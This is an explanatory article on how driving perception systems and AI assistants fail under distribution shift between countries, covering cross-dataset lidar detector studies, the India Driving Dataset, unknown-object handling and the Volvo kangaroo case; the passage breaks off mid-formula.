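# How self-driving cars and AI assistants fail when moved between countries and cultures

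## What changes when a system crosses a border

Machine-learning systems learn from examples collected in particular places. Most self-driving software learns from recordings of a limited number of cities. Chatbots and AI agents (chatbots that also carry out tasks, such as booking a trip or filling in a form) learn mostly from text, and far more of that text comes from some languages and countries than from others. When people use a system somewhere else, the data it receives can differ from its training data. This difference is called *distribution shift*. The place that supplied the training data is the *source*, and the place where people test or use the system is the *target*.

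A self-driving car trained in Pittsburgh would face several kinds of difference when waiting to turn at a similar junction in Delhi. Some are only visual, such as the light, the road surface and the lettering on signs. Some road users are new to the car, such as three-wheeled auto-rickshaws and sometimes cows. The law is different, starting with which side of the road to drive on. People also have different expectations about how close another vehicle may come, what a horn means, and who gives way when nobody clearly has to.

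The design of the software partly determines which of these differences cause failures. *Generalizing End-To-End Autonomous Driving In Real-World Environments Using Zero-Shot LLMs* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the traditional design as a chain of modules. Perception works out what is around the car, prediction estimates what others will do next, planning picks a path, and control turns the path into steering and braking. In Delhi, the perception module might miss the rickshaw, or the prediction module might misjudge where it is going, and an engineer can check each module separately. An *end-to-end* system replaces most of the chain with one model that goes from raw sensor data to a path or an action, which makes it hard to trace the cause of a bad path. *Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naeinian, Hamza and colleagues, 2026) identifies a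 further weakness. The whole model depends on one shared part that turns images into internal features, and if those features reflect the peculiarities of one city, the planning will too.

### Three kinds of shift

Let x be an input, such as a camera image, and y the right answer to it. P(x) is how often an input turns up, and P(y|x) is the probability that y is the right answer given x. Their product is P(x, y), the full distribution of inputs and answers. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (2012), Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues found that researchers were using many names for the same few ideas, and proposed definitions based on which of P(x) and P(y|x) changes.

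*Input shift* (covariate shift) means that the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while the relationship between inputs and correct outputs, P(y|x), stays the same. A car looks different in monsoon rain than in dry sunshine, but "car" is still the right label. In a hypothetical example for an assistant, people in Lagos and Leeds may word a question about how long to boil an egg differently, but the correct answer is the same.

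In *rule shift* (concept shift), P(x) stays the same and P(y|x) changes, so the same input has a different right answer. At a red light with a clear road to the right, a car may stop and then turn right in most of the United States, but must wait in most other countries. For an assistant, the date 03/04/2026 is 4 March to an American reader and 3 April to a British one. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) notes that this kind of shift can occur where classes depend on "some frame of reference", and a country is one such frame. Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered it the hardest kind of shift that anyone had tackled.

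*New classes* are things in the target that have no category in the training data. The auto-rickshaw is one, if the training set has no label for it. For an agent that fills in delivery forms, a hypothetical example is the address "200 metres south of the church", when every address in its training data had a street and a number. New classes deserve their own name because the formulas above handle them badly. If an input never occurs in the source, P(x) is zero there, and the source has no P(y|x) to compare with the target's. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) points out that the usual definitions of a change in P(y|x) break down where source and target inputs do not overlap.

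A real move from Pittsburgh to Delhi involves all three at once. Moreno-Torres and colleagues listed the case in which P(x) and P(y|x) both change, but set it aside because they considered it rare and impossible to solve. That case is normal for systems that cross borders. The three terms are therefore more useful for diagnosing a particular failure than for describing a whole move. The diagnosis matters because different failures need different remedies.

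### What an average hides

Take an invented detector whose job is to find vehicles. Its *recall*, the share of the vehicles present that it finds, is 95% for cars and 60% for auto-rickshaws, which it picks up only insofar as they resemble something it knows. In the source there are no rickshaws, so its average recall is 95%. In the target they make up 15% of traffic:

0.85 × 95% + 0.15 × 60% = 89.75%

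The detector finds cars as well as before but misses four in ten rickshaws. Rickshaws are 15% of the traffic and almost 60% of the misses. Average recall drops by about five points, which looks like a modest loss of quality across all vehicles. Someone trying to repair the system could also be misled by the average, because perfect recall on cars would raise it to 94%, nearly the old figure, without finding a single extra rickshaw. The problem is visible only when recall is reported separately for each class.

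More examples of rickshaws would probably help this detector, since the right answer to a picture of a rickshaw is the same everywhere. Turning on red is different. Suppose the input is a camera image of a red light, a clear road and no extra sign, and suppose nothing in the image gives away the country. A model trained only on American scenes learns that the turn is legal. More American scenes make it surer of that, and no less wrong in Munich. Mixing in German scenes does not rescue it either, because the best answer a model can learn from the image is an average over the countries c in its training data:

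P(legal | x) = Σ P(legal | x, c) × P(c | x)

With four American scenes for every German one, this comes to 0.8. Ten times as much data in the same proportions would only make the estimate of 0.8 more precise, while the true answer is 1 in the United States and 0 in Germany. The model is missing the country, c. It can get c from a satellite position and look up the rule in a table of local law, or it can infer c from clues in the scene such as licence plates and road markings. *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026), a set of test questions for models that take in images and text, withholds the country's name on the grounds that looking up a rule shows no understanding of the scene. That makes sense for a test of reasoning, but a car on the road can simply look the rule up.

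An experiment with simulated practice supports the same conclusion, though it mixes several kinds of shift. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), a driving model first imitated recorded drivers in Boston and then practised in simulation among copies of itself. With extra practice in Boston, its driving in Singapore improved somewhat and then levelled off. Practice on Singapore's map, without any recordings of Singaporean drivers, improved it much more.

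### Written rules and unwritten norms

A system can look up *formal rules*, the requirements stated in a law or traffic code, but not *unwritten norms*, the shared expectations that people follow even though no law contains them. *GeoDrive-Bench* also distinguishes local traffic regulations from regional driving conventions.

Driving norms can affect how a test is scored as well as how traffic behaves. nuPlan is a driving simulator based on recordings from the United States and Singapore, and its score penalises a car that comes within one second of a possible collision or strays too far from its lane. *Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used nuPlan to score human drives filmed by drones in four German cities and San Francisco. The human drivers scored about 65 out of 100 under the original limits, and the team judged that most of the penalties were for safe manoeuvres. When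 the team halved the time margin and loosened several other limits, the same drives scored about 90. It is hard to tell how much of the low original score reflects German driving habits, because the filmed streets were unusually full of pedestrians and cyclists, and people anywhere may drive with smaller margins in a crowd.

Countries should also be distinguished from cultures. A country is a legal territory, while a culture is a set of habits and expectations that a group of people share, and their boundaries rarely coincide. People in Zürich have a good deal in common with people in Munich but live under different laws. Drivers in Milan and Naples share a traffic code but have a reputation for driving very differently. Laws can also vary within a country. Some American localities have banned turning on red, and Idaho lets cyclists treat a red light as a stop sign, which many other states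 do not. Results grouped by country average over these differences.

### Testing in a place the model has never seen

*Zero-shot transfer* means using a model in the target without training it on any data from there. *Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further on a smaller set of new data, often from the target. *RoCA* (2025), which presents a method for making driving models more robust, reports results in the target city before and after adaptation, showing how much local training adds.

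Results also depend on the kind of test. An *open-loop* test compares the model's planned path with what a human driver did in a recording. Even if the plan would have put the car a metre to the left, the next image still shows the road from where the human was. In a *closed-loop* test, the model's actions change what happens next, so a small error can grow into a large one. NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark with recordings from Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore, falls in between. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) explains that in NAVSIM's first version, the model is shown one real moment and plans a four-second path that it can't revise. A simulator then scores the path while the surrounding traffic replays its recorded movements. Naeinian and colleagues still call their NAVSIM tests closed-loop, so it is worth checking what a paper means by the term.

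None of these tests shows much about how a system will perform in a new country if the data are split at random. When a team pools recordings from several cities, shuffles them and sets some aside for testing, the test scenes have the same distribution as the training scenes, so there is no shift to measure. Fixed splits can have the same problem. The standard training and test sets of nuScenes, a collection of about a thousand driving scenes, both include Boston and Singapore. With that split, one end-to-end model that Naeinian and colleagues tested strayed from the human path by 0.69 metres on average, compared with 5.86 metres when it was trained on Boston alone and tested in Singapore.

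The remedy is to remove every scene from one city or district, train on the rest, and test on the removed scenes. The result also needs a point of comparison. *CityGen* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains on all the Singapore scenes in nuScenes, tests on all the Boston ones, and uses a model trained on the full dataset as a rough upper limit on performance.

Testing a driving model in places where it has not trained matters even within one city. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, found that 89.6% of the test scenes in NAVSIM's first version lie within four metres of a training scene. They drew new boundaries so that training and test areas hardly touched, trained the same models on the old and new splits, and compared them on 7,941 scenes that neither version had trained on. The models with cameras or other sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower (out of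 100) when trained on the new split. Nearly all of the loss came at spots where a training drive in the old split had passed. Some models trained on the old split drew road layouts that no camera could see. With Pittsburgh removed from the training data altogether, two models lost about 11 points on Pittsburgh scenes and less than one point in the other cities. A model with no sensors, which cannot recognise a place, also lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh, so memory of the streets probably explains only part of the drop.

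A few months earlier, Löwens and colleagues had concluded instead that models were not simply memorising locations during training, because they saw no drop in performance when they held out Pittsburgh. They did find that knowledge of a place can help a model considerably. Their planner scored 91.1 on NAVSIM when it used stored features from earlier drives at the same spot instead of camera images, against 93.7 with cameras and 72.9 with neither. Their Pittsburgh test included artificially re-rendered views, while Poh and colleagues used only recorded scenes. The evidence for memorising now looks strong on recorded scenes, but the question is open for re-rendered ones.

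A low score in a foreign city missing from the training data still does not prove that the border is to blame, because a system may also score poorly in an unseen city at home. The planners in *Shift & Drift* receive a map and a list of nearby objects instead of camera images, so a city's appearance cannot affect them. Diffusion Planner, which learned by imitating human drivers, fell from 89.87 on nuPlan's usual test to 21.50 in Munich, in a closed-loop simulation with the loosened limits. But it scored only 36.80 in San Francisco, which was also missing from its training data, and scored higher than that in the German town of Sindelfingen. CaRL, which learned by trial and error in simulation, scored 86.47 in San Francisco and between 58 and 74 in the German cities, which fits a border effect better.

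### Where a system is meant to work

No company can test everywhere, so driving systems come with a formal statement of their limits, the *operational design domain* (ODD). BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) uses the definition from the engineering standard SAE J3016, which covers the conditions a system is designed for, including geography, time of day and type of road. An international specification, iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles*, treats the domain as unlimited only for "level 5" automation, where a car can drive itself anywhere. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that in June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. According to the law firm Sidley, the draft required manufacturers to describe the domain, including its geographic limits and the other road users in it.

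According to guidance from the University of York, the vehicle itself must also detect when it has left these conditions, and then hand control to a human driver or bring itself to a safe state. Strange objects and strange light change P(x), which a monitor for unusual inputs can detect. Under pure rule shift, the inputs look normal. A red light in Munich can look just like one in Pittsburgh, so the car can detect the change in rules only from its map or position.

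## Car detectors trained in Germany and tested in the United States

In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) found that the accuracy of car detectors fell sharply when they were trained in one country and tested in the other, even though both countries agree on what counts as a car. The researchers were surprised to find that the main cause was a difference in size, because American cars are larger on average than German ones.

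Their detectors relied on lidar, a sensor that sends out laser pulses and times the reflections. The result is a *point cloud*, a set of points in three dimensions that mark the surfaces the pulses hit. The team took five public datasets of driving scenes in which annotators had drawn boxes around the cars:

| Dataset | Where recorded | Average car: length × width × height (m) | Lidar points per car |
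|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Karlsruhe, Germany | 3.89 × 1.62 × 1.53 | 838 |
| Argoverse | Miami, Pittsburgh | 4.51 × 1.96 × 1.69 | 557 |
| nuScenes | Boston, Singapore | 4.64 × 1.96 × 1.73 | 86 |
| Lyft | Palo Alto | 4.73 × 1.91 × 1.71 | 614 |
| Waymo | Phoenix, Mountain View, San Francisco | 4.80 × 2.11 × 1.79 | 1,356 |

KITTI, the only German dataset of the five, was for years the standard benchmark for this task, although it covers one mid-sized city and its surroundings, by day and in clear weather. The team converted the other four to KITTI's format and ignored cars more than 70 metres away. They then trained two detectors, PointRCNN and PIXOR, on each dataset and tested them on all five. Both detectors use lidar but not camera images. PointRCNN works on the lidar points directly, while PIXOR first sorts them into a grid of small cells.

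### How to score a box

For each car, a detector outputs a box with a position, a length, width and height, and a direction. The standard way to score it is *intersection over union* (IoU), which compares the detector's box with the annotator's:

IoU = volume that both boxes share / volume that the two boxes cover together

IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. Wang and colleagues followed KITTI in counting a car as detected only if the IoU was above 0.7. *Average precision* (AP) summarizes the results on a scale from 0 to 100, and is high when a detector finds most of the cars and raises few false alarms.

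The threshold is strict enough that an error in length alone can make a detection fail. Suppose a pickup truck is 5.8 metres long, and a detector places a box exactly at its centre, with the right direction, width and height, but makes it 3.89 metres long, the KITTI average. The box lies entirely inside the true one and differs only in length, so the IoU is 3.89 / 5.8 = 0.67. This is below the threshold, so the truck is counted as missed and the box as a false alarm, even though the detector found the truck.

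A box can also fail because of smaller errors in all three dimensions. A box of average KITTI size, placed perfectly on a car of average Waymo size, has 81% of the right length, 77% of the right width and 85% of the right height. A box with only one of these errors would pass, but with all three the overlap is 0.81 × 0.77 × 0.85 = 0.53, which is too low.

### The drop in accuracy

The table gives PointRCNN's AP for cars that are at most partly hidden. Each row is a training set and each column a test set.

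| Trained on | KITTI | Argoverse | nuScenes | Lyft | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 68.9 | 22.3 | 8.3 | 33.7 | 12.3 |
| Argoverse | 31.4 | 44.2 | 11.8 | 42.1 | 35.1 |
| nuScenes | 10.7 | 17.1 | 21.2 | 25.0 | 30.8 |
| Lyft | 34.3 | 35.3 | 12.3 | 65.5 | 53.2 |
| Waymo | 13.2 | 29.8 | 13.7 | 53.8 | 67.9 |

The PointRCNN detector trained in Germany scored 12.3 on Waymo's scenes, while the one trained on Waymo's own data scored 67.9. The drop was about as large in the opposite direction, from 68.9 to 13.2. Another detector, PIXOR, often lost even more.

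Scores are best compared down a column, because some test sets are harder than others. For example, the detector trained on nuScenes did better on Waymo's scenes (30.8) than on its own (21.2), probably because the nuScenes lidar records so few points on each car. Detectors trained on Argoverse and Lyft, both recorded in the United States, scored 35.1 and 53.2 on Waymo. They lost 15 to 33 points even though they were trained and tested in the same country, so the change of country can't fully explain the 56 points that the German detector lost.

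### Too small for America

A detector can score badly because it misses cars, or because it finds them but draws inaccurate boxes. To tell these apart, Wang and colleagues lowered the IoU threshold on KITTI. Below about 0.4, the detectors trained on the other four datasets scored about as well as the one trained on KITTI, so they were finding the German cars but drawing the boxes inaccurately.

The team then gave every box that overlapped a car at least loosely (an IoU above 0.2) the car's true size, without changing the box's position or direction. The KITTI detector's score on Waymo rose from 12.3 to 63.0, and the Waymo detector's score on KITTI rose from 13.2 to 60.6. On nuScenes, the KITTI detector gained only about 10 points.

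A car's size is hard to estimate because lidar measures only the surfaces that face the sensor. When a car is straight ahead, most of the points may lie on its rear, so the detector has to estimate its length based on the cars in the training data. The Waymo detector's boxes on KITTI shrank a little towards German sizes, so the detector got some size information from the points, but the boxes stayed close to the sizes it had learned in America.

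The failure therefore involves a rule shift as well as an input shift. The correct box for the same patch of points on a rear bumper is longer in Phoenix than in Karlsruhe, because the cars there are longer.

### The repair

The team's method, *statistical normalization*, can correct a detector that has learned the wrong average car size. It needs the average length, width and height of the target's cars. It works as follows for a move from KITTI to Waymo.

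1. Subtract the source averages from the target averages. Waymo's cars are 0.91 metres longer, 0.49 metres wider and 0.26 metres higher.
2. Add these differences to every labelled car in the German scenes, so that a box 3.9 metres long becomes 4.8 metres long.
3. Stretch the lidar points inside each box to fit the new size, and put them back into the scene.
4. Fine-tune the already trained detector on the altered German scenes.

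The score on Waymo rose from 12.3 to 49.4, even though the training used no American scenes. For nearby, fully visible cars, it rose from 11.9 to 53.3, the 41.4-point gain reported in the paper's introduction.

A simpler version skips the training and adds the size differences to each box the detector produces. It barely helped on Waymo (13.1), and when the detector was trained in the United States and tested in Germany, it lowered an already poor score from 13.2 to 3.7. The boxes had already shifted slightly towards the target sizes, so adding the full difference overshot them.

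The average car sizes for the target in the main experiment came from the target datasets' labels, which a company entering a new country wouldn't have. The team therefore repeated the experiment with average sizes from German and American car sales. They also tried fine-tuning on ten labelled scenes from the target. The next table compares these options for the detector trained on KITTI.

| Tested on | No repair | Averages from car sales | Averages from target labels | Ten labelled target scenes | Trained on target |
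|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse | 22.3 | 29.1 | 38.2 | 37.3 | 44.2 |
| nuScenes | 8.3 | 13.0 | 16.4 | 12.5 | 21.2 |
| Lyft | 33.7 | 47.6 | 53.1 | 53.4 | 65.5 |
| Waymo | 12.3 | 22.9 | 49.4 | 55.3 | 67.9 |

Normalization helped much less between the American datasets, where average car sizes are closer. The Lyft detector lost two points on Waymo, while the Argoverse detector gained about eight. This fits the diagnosis of a size mismatch, since a method that improved detectors in general would have helped everywhere.

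### How much of the gap is geography

Wang and colleagues concluded that differences in car size between regions explain most of the gap. The evidence that box size matters is very good, but it is less clear whether the sizes differ because of geography. The results with car sales are the best evidence on this, because sales figures reflect which cars people buy and aren't affected by sensors or annotators.

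Correcting the detector with average car sizes from the target labels closed between 61% and 73% of the gap between the uncorrected detector and one trained on the target data. Using average sizes from car sales closed between 19% and 44%. The paper describes the sales version as slightly worse, which is fair for Lyft but understates the difference for Waymo, where it achieved less than a third of the gain from the target labels.

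The reason is probably the width of the boxes. In the sales data, American cars are 0.75 metres longer than German ones, close to the 0.78-metre difference in box length between KITTI and the other datasets. But American cars are only 0.14 metres wider, while the boxes differ in width by 0.37 metres on average, and by 0.49 metres for Waymo. Winter, Wawrzyński and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Diversity-Aware Domain Adaptation for 3D Object detection*, point to a likely cause. Waymo instructs annotators to include the side mirrors in the box, and KITTI's boxes leave them out. A detector can therefore lose points on Waymo's Phoenix data for a box that would be correct for the same car in KITTI's Karlsruhe data.

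The datasets also categorise vehicles differently. According to Wang and colleagues, Waymo puts all kinds of vehicles into one category, so a test on cars has to count them all as cars. A Ford F-series pickup counts as a car in Argoverse but sometimes as a truck in nuScenes. The dates of the data also matter, because KITTI was recorded in 2011 and the sales figures cover the four years before the study.

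A detector can perform much worse on a new dataset even when it was trained on data from the same country. *An Investigation of Beam Density on LiDAR Object Detection Performance* (Griesbacher and Fruhwirth-Reisinger, 2025) uses two German datasets, one recorded from a truck with the main lidar 3.41 metres above the ground, and the other from the roof of a lower vehicle, at 1.78 metres. On the truck data, a detector trained on the rooftop data scored 21.0, while one trained on the truck data scored 65.5. The average sizes of the labelled cars also differed noticeably between the two datasets.

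The number of laser beams seems to explain only a small part of the 44-point gap between the two German datasets. The truck's main lidar had 128 beams and the rooftop one had 32. To isolate the effect of beams, the researchers thinned out the lidar data in a third dataset, recorded in 15 European countries, and left everything else the same. When tested with 32 beams, a detector trained with 128 scored 50.4, about five points below the 55.7 of one trained with 32. Mounting height, box sizes and missing labels on distant cars in the rooftop data remain possible causes, but the study couldn't separate them.

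In *An Empirical Study of the Generalization Ability of Lidar 3D Object Detectors* (2024), Eskandar had also tried to separate the effects of location, sensor and weather. To test the effect of the sensor, Eskandar reduced KITTI's lidar scans from 64 lines to 32 and then 16. On 32-line scans, a detector trained on 64 lines scored 77.6 for cars, against 81.5 for one trained on 32 lines. On 16-line scans, the difference grew to about 19 points (54.1 against 72.7), but including thinned scans in the detector's training removed nearly all of it. For weather, detectors trained on Waymo's clear-weather scenes did about as well in rainy Kirkland, Washington, as detectors trained on data from Kirkland, and sometimes better.

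To study the effect of location, Eskandar used the move from Waymo to KITTI, two datasets whose main lidars both have 64 beams. Many detectors start from an *anchor*, a template box of fixed size that they adjust to fit each car. Changing only the anchor's size, without retraining, raised one detector's score on KITTI from 16.4 to 66.8. Adjusting the anchor added less than three points to the same detector's score on the move from Waymo to nuScenes, where average car sizes are much closer.

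This strongly supports the idea that the detectors recognise foreign cars but get their scale wrong. It is weaker evidence about geography, because Waymo's mirrors also affect this comparison. Eskandar chose the anchor by trying sizes on labelled KITTI scenes, so the 66.8 is what a well-chosen anchor can achieve, not what someone without those labels would get. The best anchor was always smaller than the one used in training, even when the target cars were larger, which doesn't fit a simple explanation based on car size.

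Camera-based systems have a similar problem. In simulation, changing only the arrangement of the cameras substantially changes a model's accuracy on the same streets. A company that enters a new country with a new vehicle may therefore blame the country for errors caused by the new camera arrangement.

These studies can't support a single figure for the effect of geography. The sales figures suggest that differences between the cars people buy explain between a fifth and two-fifths of the drop from KITTI to the other datasets. That estimate could be too low, because the correction shifts every car's size by the same amount and leaves the mix of small and large cars unchanged. Much of the rest of the drop comes from how the datasets were made.

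### Adapting detectors to a new region today

For someone who just wants a working detector, the cause of the failure matters less than how much work it takes to fix, and that has fallen considerably. Winter and colleagues investigated how few labelled target scenes would be enough. They first altered the source data so that car sizes and the density of lidar points matched the target. They trained the detector on this data, ran it on unlabelled target scenes, and recorded which of its internal units responded most strongly to each object it found. An algorithm then picked ten scenes that differed from one another and mixed familiar and unfamiliar responses. The team used labels for those ten scenes to fine-tune the detector in small steps, so that it stayed close to what it had already learned.

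These are the AP scores for cars, again at an IoU threshold of 0.7. They come from a newer detector, PV-RCNN, so they can't be compared directly with the 2020 figures.

| Method | Waymo to KITTI | Waymo to nuScenes |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 29.2 | 19.2 |
| Statistical normalization | 63.6 | 22.3 |
| CMT (2024), no target labels | 74.5 | 26.4 |
| Bi3D (2023), 281 labelled scenes | 78.0 | 30.8 |
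| Winter and colleagues, 10 labelled scenes | 79.2 | 29.6 |
| Winter and colleagues, 100 labelled scenes | 82.2 | 32.1 |
| Trained on the target | 84.7 | 35.5 |

Ten scenes take a few minutes to label, by the team's estimate, and on KITTI they brought the detector within six points of one trained on the full German dataset. The algorithm that selects the scenes accounts for only a small part of the improvement. On the move to nuScenes, fine-tuning on ten scenes with corrected car sizes gained 5.6 points, matching the lidar density added 2.8, and the selection algorithm added 2.1. With 100 scenes, the selection algorithm added half a point.

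Adapting a detector to new datasets can also make it less accurate on its original one. When the team fine-tuned a Waymo detector on a mixture of ten scenes each from KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo, its score on KITTI rose from 7.7 to 81.2, but its score on Waymo fell from 67.2 to 35.3. (This experiment used another detector, called TED.) Contradictory labels may be part of the reason. If one dataset's labels include mirrors and another's don't, the detector may learn a compromise, as in the red-light example. The researchers concluded that a company should adapt its detector separately for each region.

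The newest methods try to adapt the detector while it is in use, without labels. *FIND* (Li, Hu and Duan, 2026) splits the shape of each detected object into coarse and fine components. It learns to filter out the components that vary a lot from object to object, because these also tend to differ between datasets. One copy of the detector produces provisional labels from the filtered points. A second copy learns to give the same answers from points whose unstable components have been deliberately disturbed. In transfers from nuScenes and Waymo to KITTI, this beat earlier methods of the same kind by 3.24 AP points on average.

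These tests still usually use KITTI, recorded in Karlsruhe fifteen years ago, to represent the foreign country. Winter and colleagues' main results also cover only cars, in Germany, Singapore and a few American cities. It is an open question whether ten labelled scenes would be enough in Delhi, where some vehicles fit no category in the training data.

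## Vehicles, animals and signs missing from the training data

Cityscapes, a widely used set of labelled images from mostly German cities, has no category for auto-rickshaws or animals. *IDD* (Varma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2018) introduced the India Driving Dataset to fill this gap, with 10,004 images from 182 drives in and around Bangalore and Hyderabad.

As in Cityscapes, annotators marked every pixel of each image as road, car, sky and so on. A model then learns to do the same with new images, a task known as *semantic segmentation*. The team chose some of the new categories after seeing the mistakes a Cityscapes-trained model made on images from India. The model often mistook flat ground beside the road for road, so IDD has separate labels for road, ground that is drivable but unsafe, and ground that isn't drivable.

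Auto-rickshaws have their own category because they behave very differently from cars. Their drivers are less likely to keep to lanes or obey traffic lights. Animals are rare in the images but matter for navigation. One picture shows a herd of buffaloes on the road at dusk. Billboards can serve as landmarks or identify a driving-school car. "Fallback" categories cover objects that fit no other category, such as unusual vehicles.

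### European-trained models on Indian roads

The score for this task is again intersection over union, but measured in pixels instead of volume. The team averaged it over 16 categories that IDD shares with Cityscapes and two other datasets. These are some of the results, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Trained on | Tested on | Average of 16 categories | Road | Person | Car | Truck | Bus | Traffic sign |
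|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | Cityscapes | 76 | 98 | 81 | 94 | 56 | 78 | 77 |
| Cityscapes | IDD | 34 | 72 | 30 | 58 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| IDD | IDD | 70 | 92 | 73 | 89 | 79 | 78 | 60 |
| IDD | Cityscapes | 49 | 81 | 74 | 85 | 16 | 17 | 25 |

The model trained on Cityscapes scored less than half as high on Indian images as the one trained on IDD. Most of the drop comes from an input shift rather than new classes, because the average leaves out rickshaws, animals and billboards. These classes may still have lowered the scores indirectly, if the model marked rickshaws as cars. Varma and colleagues point out that Indian vehicles vary more in age and wear, and that dust, smog and heavy shadows change how everything looks.

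The cameras differed too, so conditions in India don't necessarily account for the whole gap. Differences in labelling are a less likely cause here than they were with Waymo's side mirrors, because the annotators first practised on Cityscapes images until they matched more than 95% of the original labels.

The model trained on Indian images did better on European roads than the European model did on Indian ones. It marked people and cars in Cityscapes almost as well as the European model, although it did badly on trucks and buses. IDD's greater variety may have helped, but so may its size, since it has twice as many images as Cityscapes.

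Adding a category doesn't guarantee that a model will learn it. Even the model trained on IDD scored below 25 on the fallback category for vehicles, and it often confused billboards with traffic signs.

### What a detector does with an unknown object

Most detectors choose from a fixed list of categories. For each region of an image, a typical detector calculates a score z for every category k on the list, including one for "background", and turns the scores into probabilities:

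p(k) = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

Some detectors divide a total probability of 1 among the categories on their list, which leaves nothing for "something else". Suppose a detector without a rickshaw category gives a rickshaw 0.5 for motorcycle, 0.2 for car and 0.3 for background. The system reports a motorcycle if its threshold is 0.4 and nothing if it is 0.6. It can also report a motorcycle in one image and miss the same rickshaw in the next. Other detectors score each category separately, so all the scores can be low, but then they ignore the object. A segmentation model has to give every pixel some label.

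A detector normally learns to treat everything the annotators left unmarked as background, so if the training images contain unlabelled cows, it learns to ignore cows.

A car that misclassifies an object can also mispredict its movement. This happened in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she was crossing a road with her bicycle, although the accident had nothing to do with a change of country. The US accident investigators' *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that the system used an object's category to estimate its probable path and intention. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, the radar first detected Herzberg about six seconds before the impact, but the software couldn't classify anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk. For five seconds the software switched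 between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Whenever it chose vehicle or bicycle, it assumed that she would travel along the neighbouring lane instead of across the road.

Software that mistakes a rickshaw for a car could make a similar error. Suppose a rickshaw is waiting at a light in front of a self-driving car, and the software predicts that it will accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, as a car might, but the rickshaw accelerates at only 1. After three seconds the rickshaw is 4.5 metres short of its predicted position, about the length of a car. If the detector misses the rickshaw altogether, the planner will not slow down for it unless another sensor detects an obstacle.

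### Newer detectors and local data

Studies from Bengaluru (formerly Bangalore) have tested how much local training data helps newer detectors. They use mean average precision (mAP), which is AP averaged over categories and, here, over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. *The Urban Vision Hackathon Dataset and Models* (2025), from the Indian Institute of Science, used images from traffic cameras. Its best locally trained detector scored an mAP of 67 on cars, buses and trucks, compared with 40 for a detector trained on COCO, a general collection of everyday photographs.

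*BMD-45* (Sharma, Mhatre and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger gap, but it used images from the same institute's labelling competition, so it isn't independent confirmation. On cars, buses and vans, a detector scored 83.8 when trained on the Bengaluru images and 33.6 when trained on footage of Chinese highways. However, the Chinese footage shows only about 8,200 different vehicles at 24 locations, while the Bengaluru images come from 3,679 cameras. Volunteers also made the Bengaluru labels by correcting boxes from the same type of detector, which may have favoured the version trained there. But another type of detector had a similar gap (79.5 against 23.2), so the labelling method is unlikely to explain much of the difference.

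Training data from the right country can still be unsuitable if it was filmed from a different viewpoint. On about 3,000 Bengaluru images labelled by experts, the best detector trained on IDD scored only 46. IDD's images were taken from a car, while the Bengaluru cameras are mounted several metres above the street. Training on a small dataset from Indian traffic cameras gave a lower score, 39, probably because that dataset contains few distinct views. Because the test images were taken from above the street, these scores don't predict how well a detector would work in a car in Bengaluru, especially at night, since all the test images were taken between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m.

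Adding one missing category to an existing detector can work fairly well. *Eyes on the Road* (2026), a study of where motorcycle and scooter riders look in Indian traffic, fine-tuned a COCO-trained detector on auto-rickshaws. The detector found 75.9% of the rickshaws present, and 92.7% of the rickshaws it reported were real. That is good enough for many kinds of research, but a car that missed one rickshaw in four would need other sensors to make up for it.

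### Detectors that take their categories as words

An *open-vocabulary* detector can look for categories that nobody labelled in its training images. It converts image regions and phrases into lists of numbers, and learns from images paired with text to give a region and a matching phrase similar numbers. An engineer can then type "auto-rickshaw", and the detector marks the regions whose numbers are closest to those of the phrase.

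Open-vocabulary detectors remove the need to label rickshaws before looking for them, but someone still has to think of the word, and the detector must have learned what a rickshaw looks like from the angle in question. Sharma and colleagues tested one such detector, Grounding DINO, presented at a 2024 conference, on the expert-labelled images without any local training, and it scored 13. That score is an average over vehicle types, so it doesn't show how well the detector found rickshaws, and newer models may well do better. Even a perfect detector would only identify rickshaws, and the prediction module would still need data on how they move.

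Computing power is another constraint. *Robust Object Detection with Pseudo Labels from VLMs using Per-Object Co-teaching* (2025) describes large open-vocabulary models as impractical to run in a car, but useful for labelling images automatically. A smaller, faster detector can then learn from those labels. Some open-vocabulary detectors are lighter. According to *YOLO for Knowledge Extraction from Vehicle Images* (2025), YOLO-World runs in real time, partly because it converts its list of words into numbers in advance. Its list is therefore as fixed during a drive as any other detector's.

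### Volvo and the kangaroos

Recognising an animal may not be enough if the software makes assumptions about how animals move. GoAuto's *Volvo readying roo recognition* (2013) reported that a Volvo director expected the company's animal detection to need only calibration for kangaroos. In 2015 Volvo sent a team to film kangaroos at a nature reserve near Canberra, because its earlier research had covered moose, reindeer and cows, which are larger and slower. The World Economic Forum's *Kangaroos are confusing self-driving cars* (2017) reported that after 18 months of study, Volvo still had no reliable way to detect kangaroos.

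The problem was that a kangaroo in mid-air looked further away, and then looked closer when it landed. ITS International's *kangaroos confusing autonomous vehicles* explains that the system judged distance using the ground as a reference. In the simplest version of this method, a camera at height h assumes that the lowest visible point of an object touches a flat road. If the animal is really at distance d, with its feet at height a above the road, the line of sight past its feet reaches the ground further on:

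estimated distance = d × h / (h − a)

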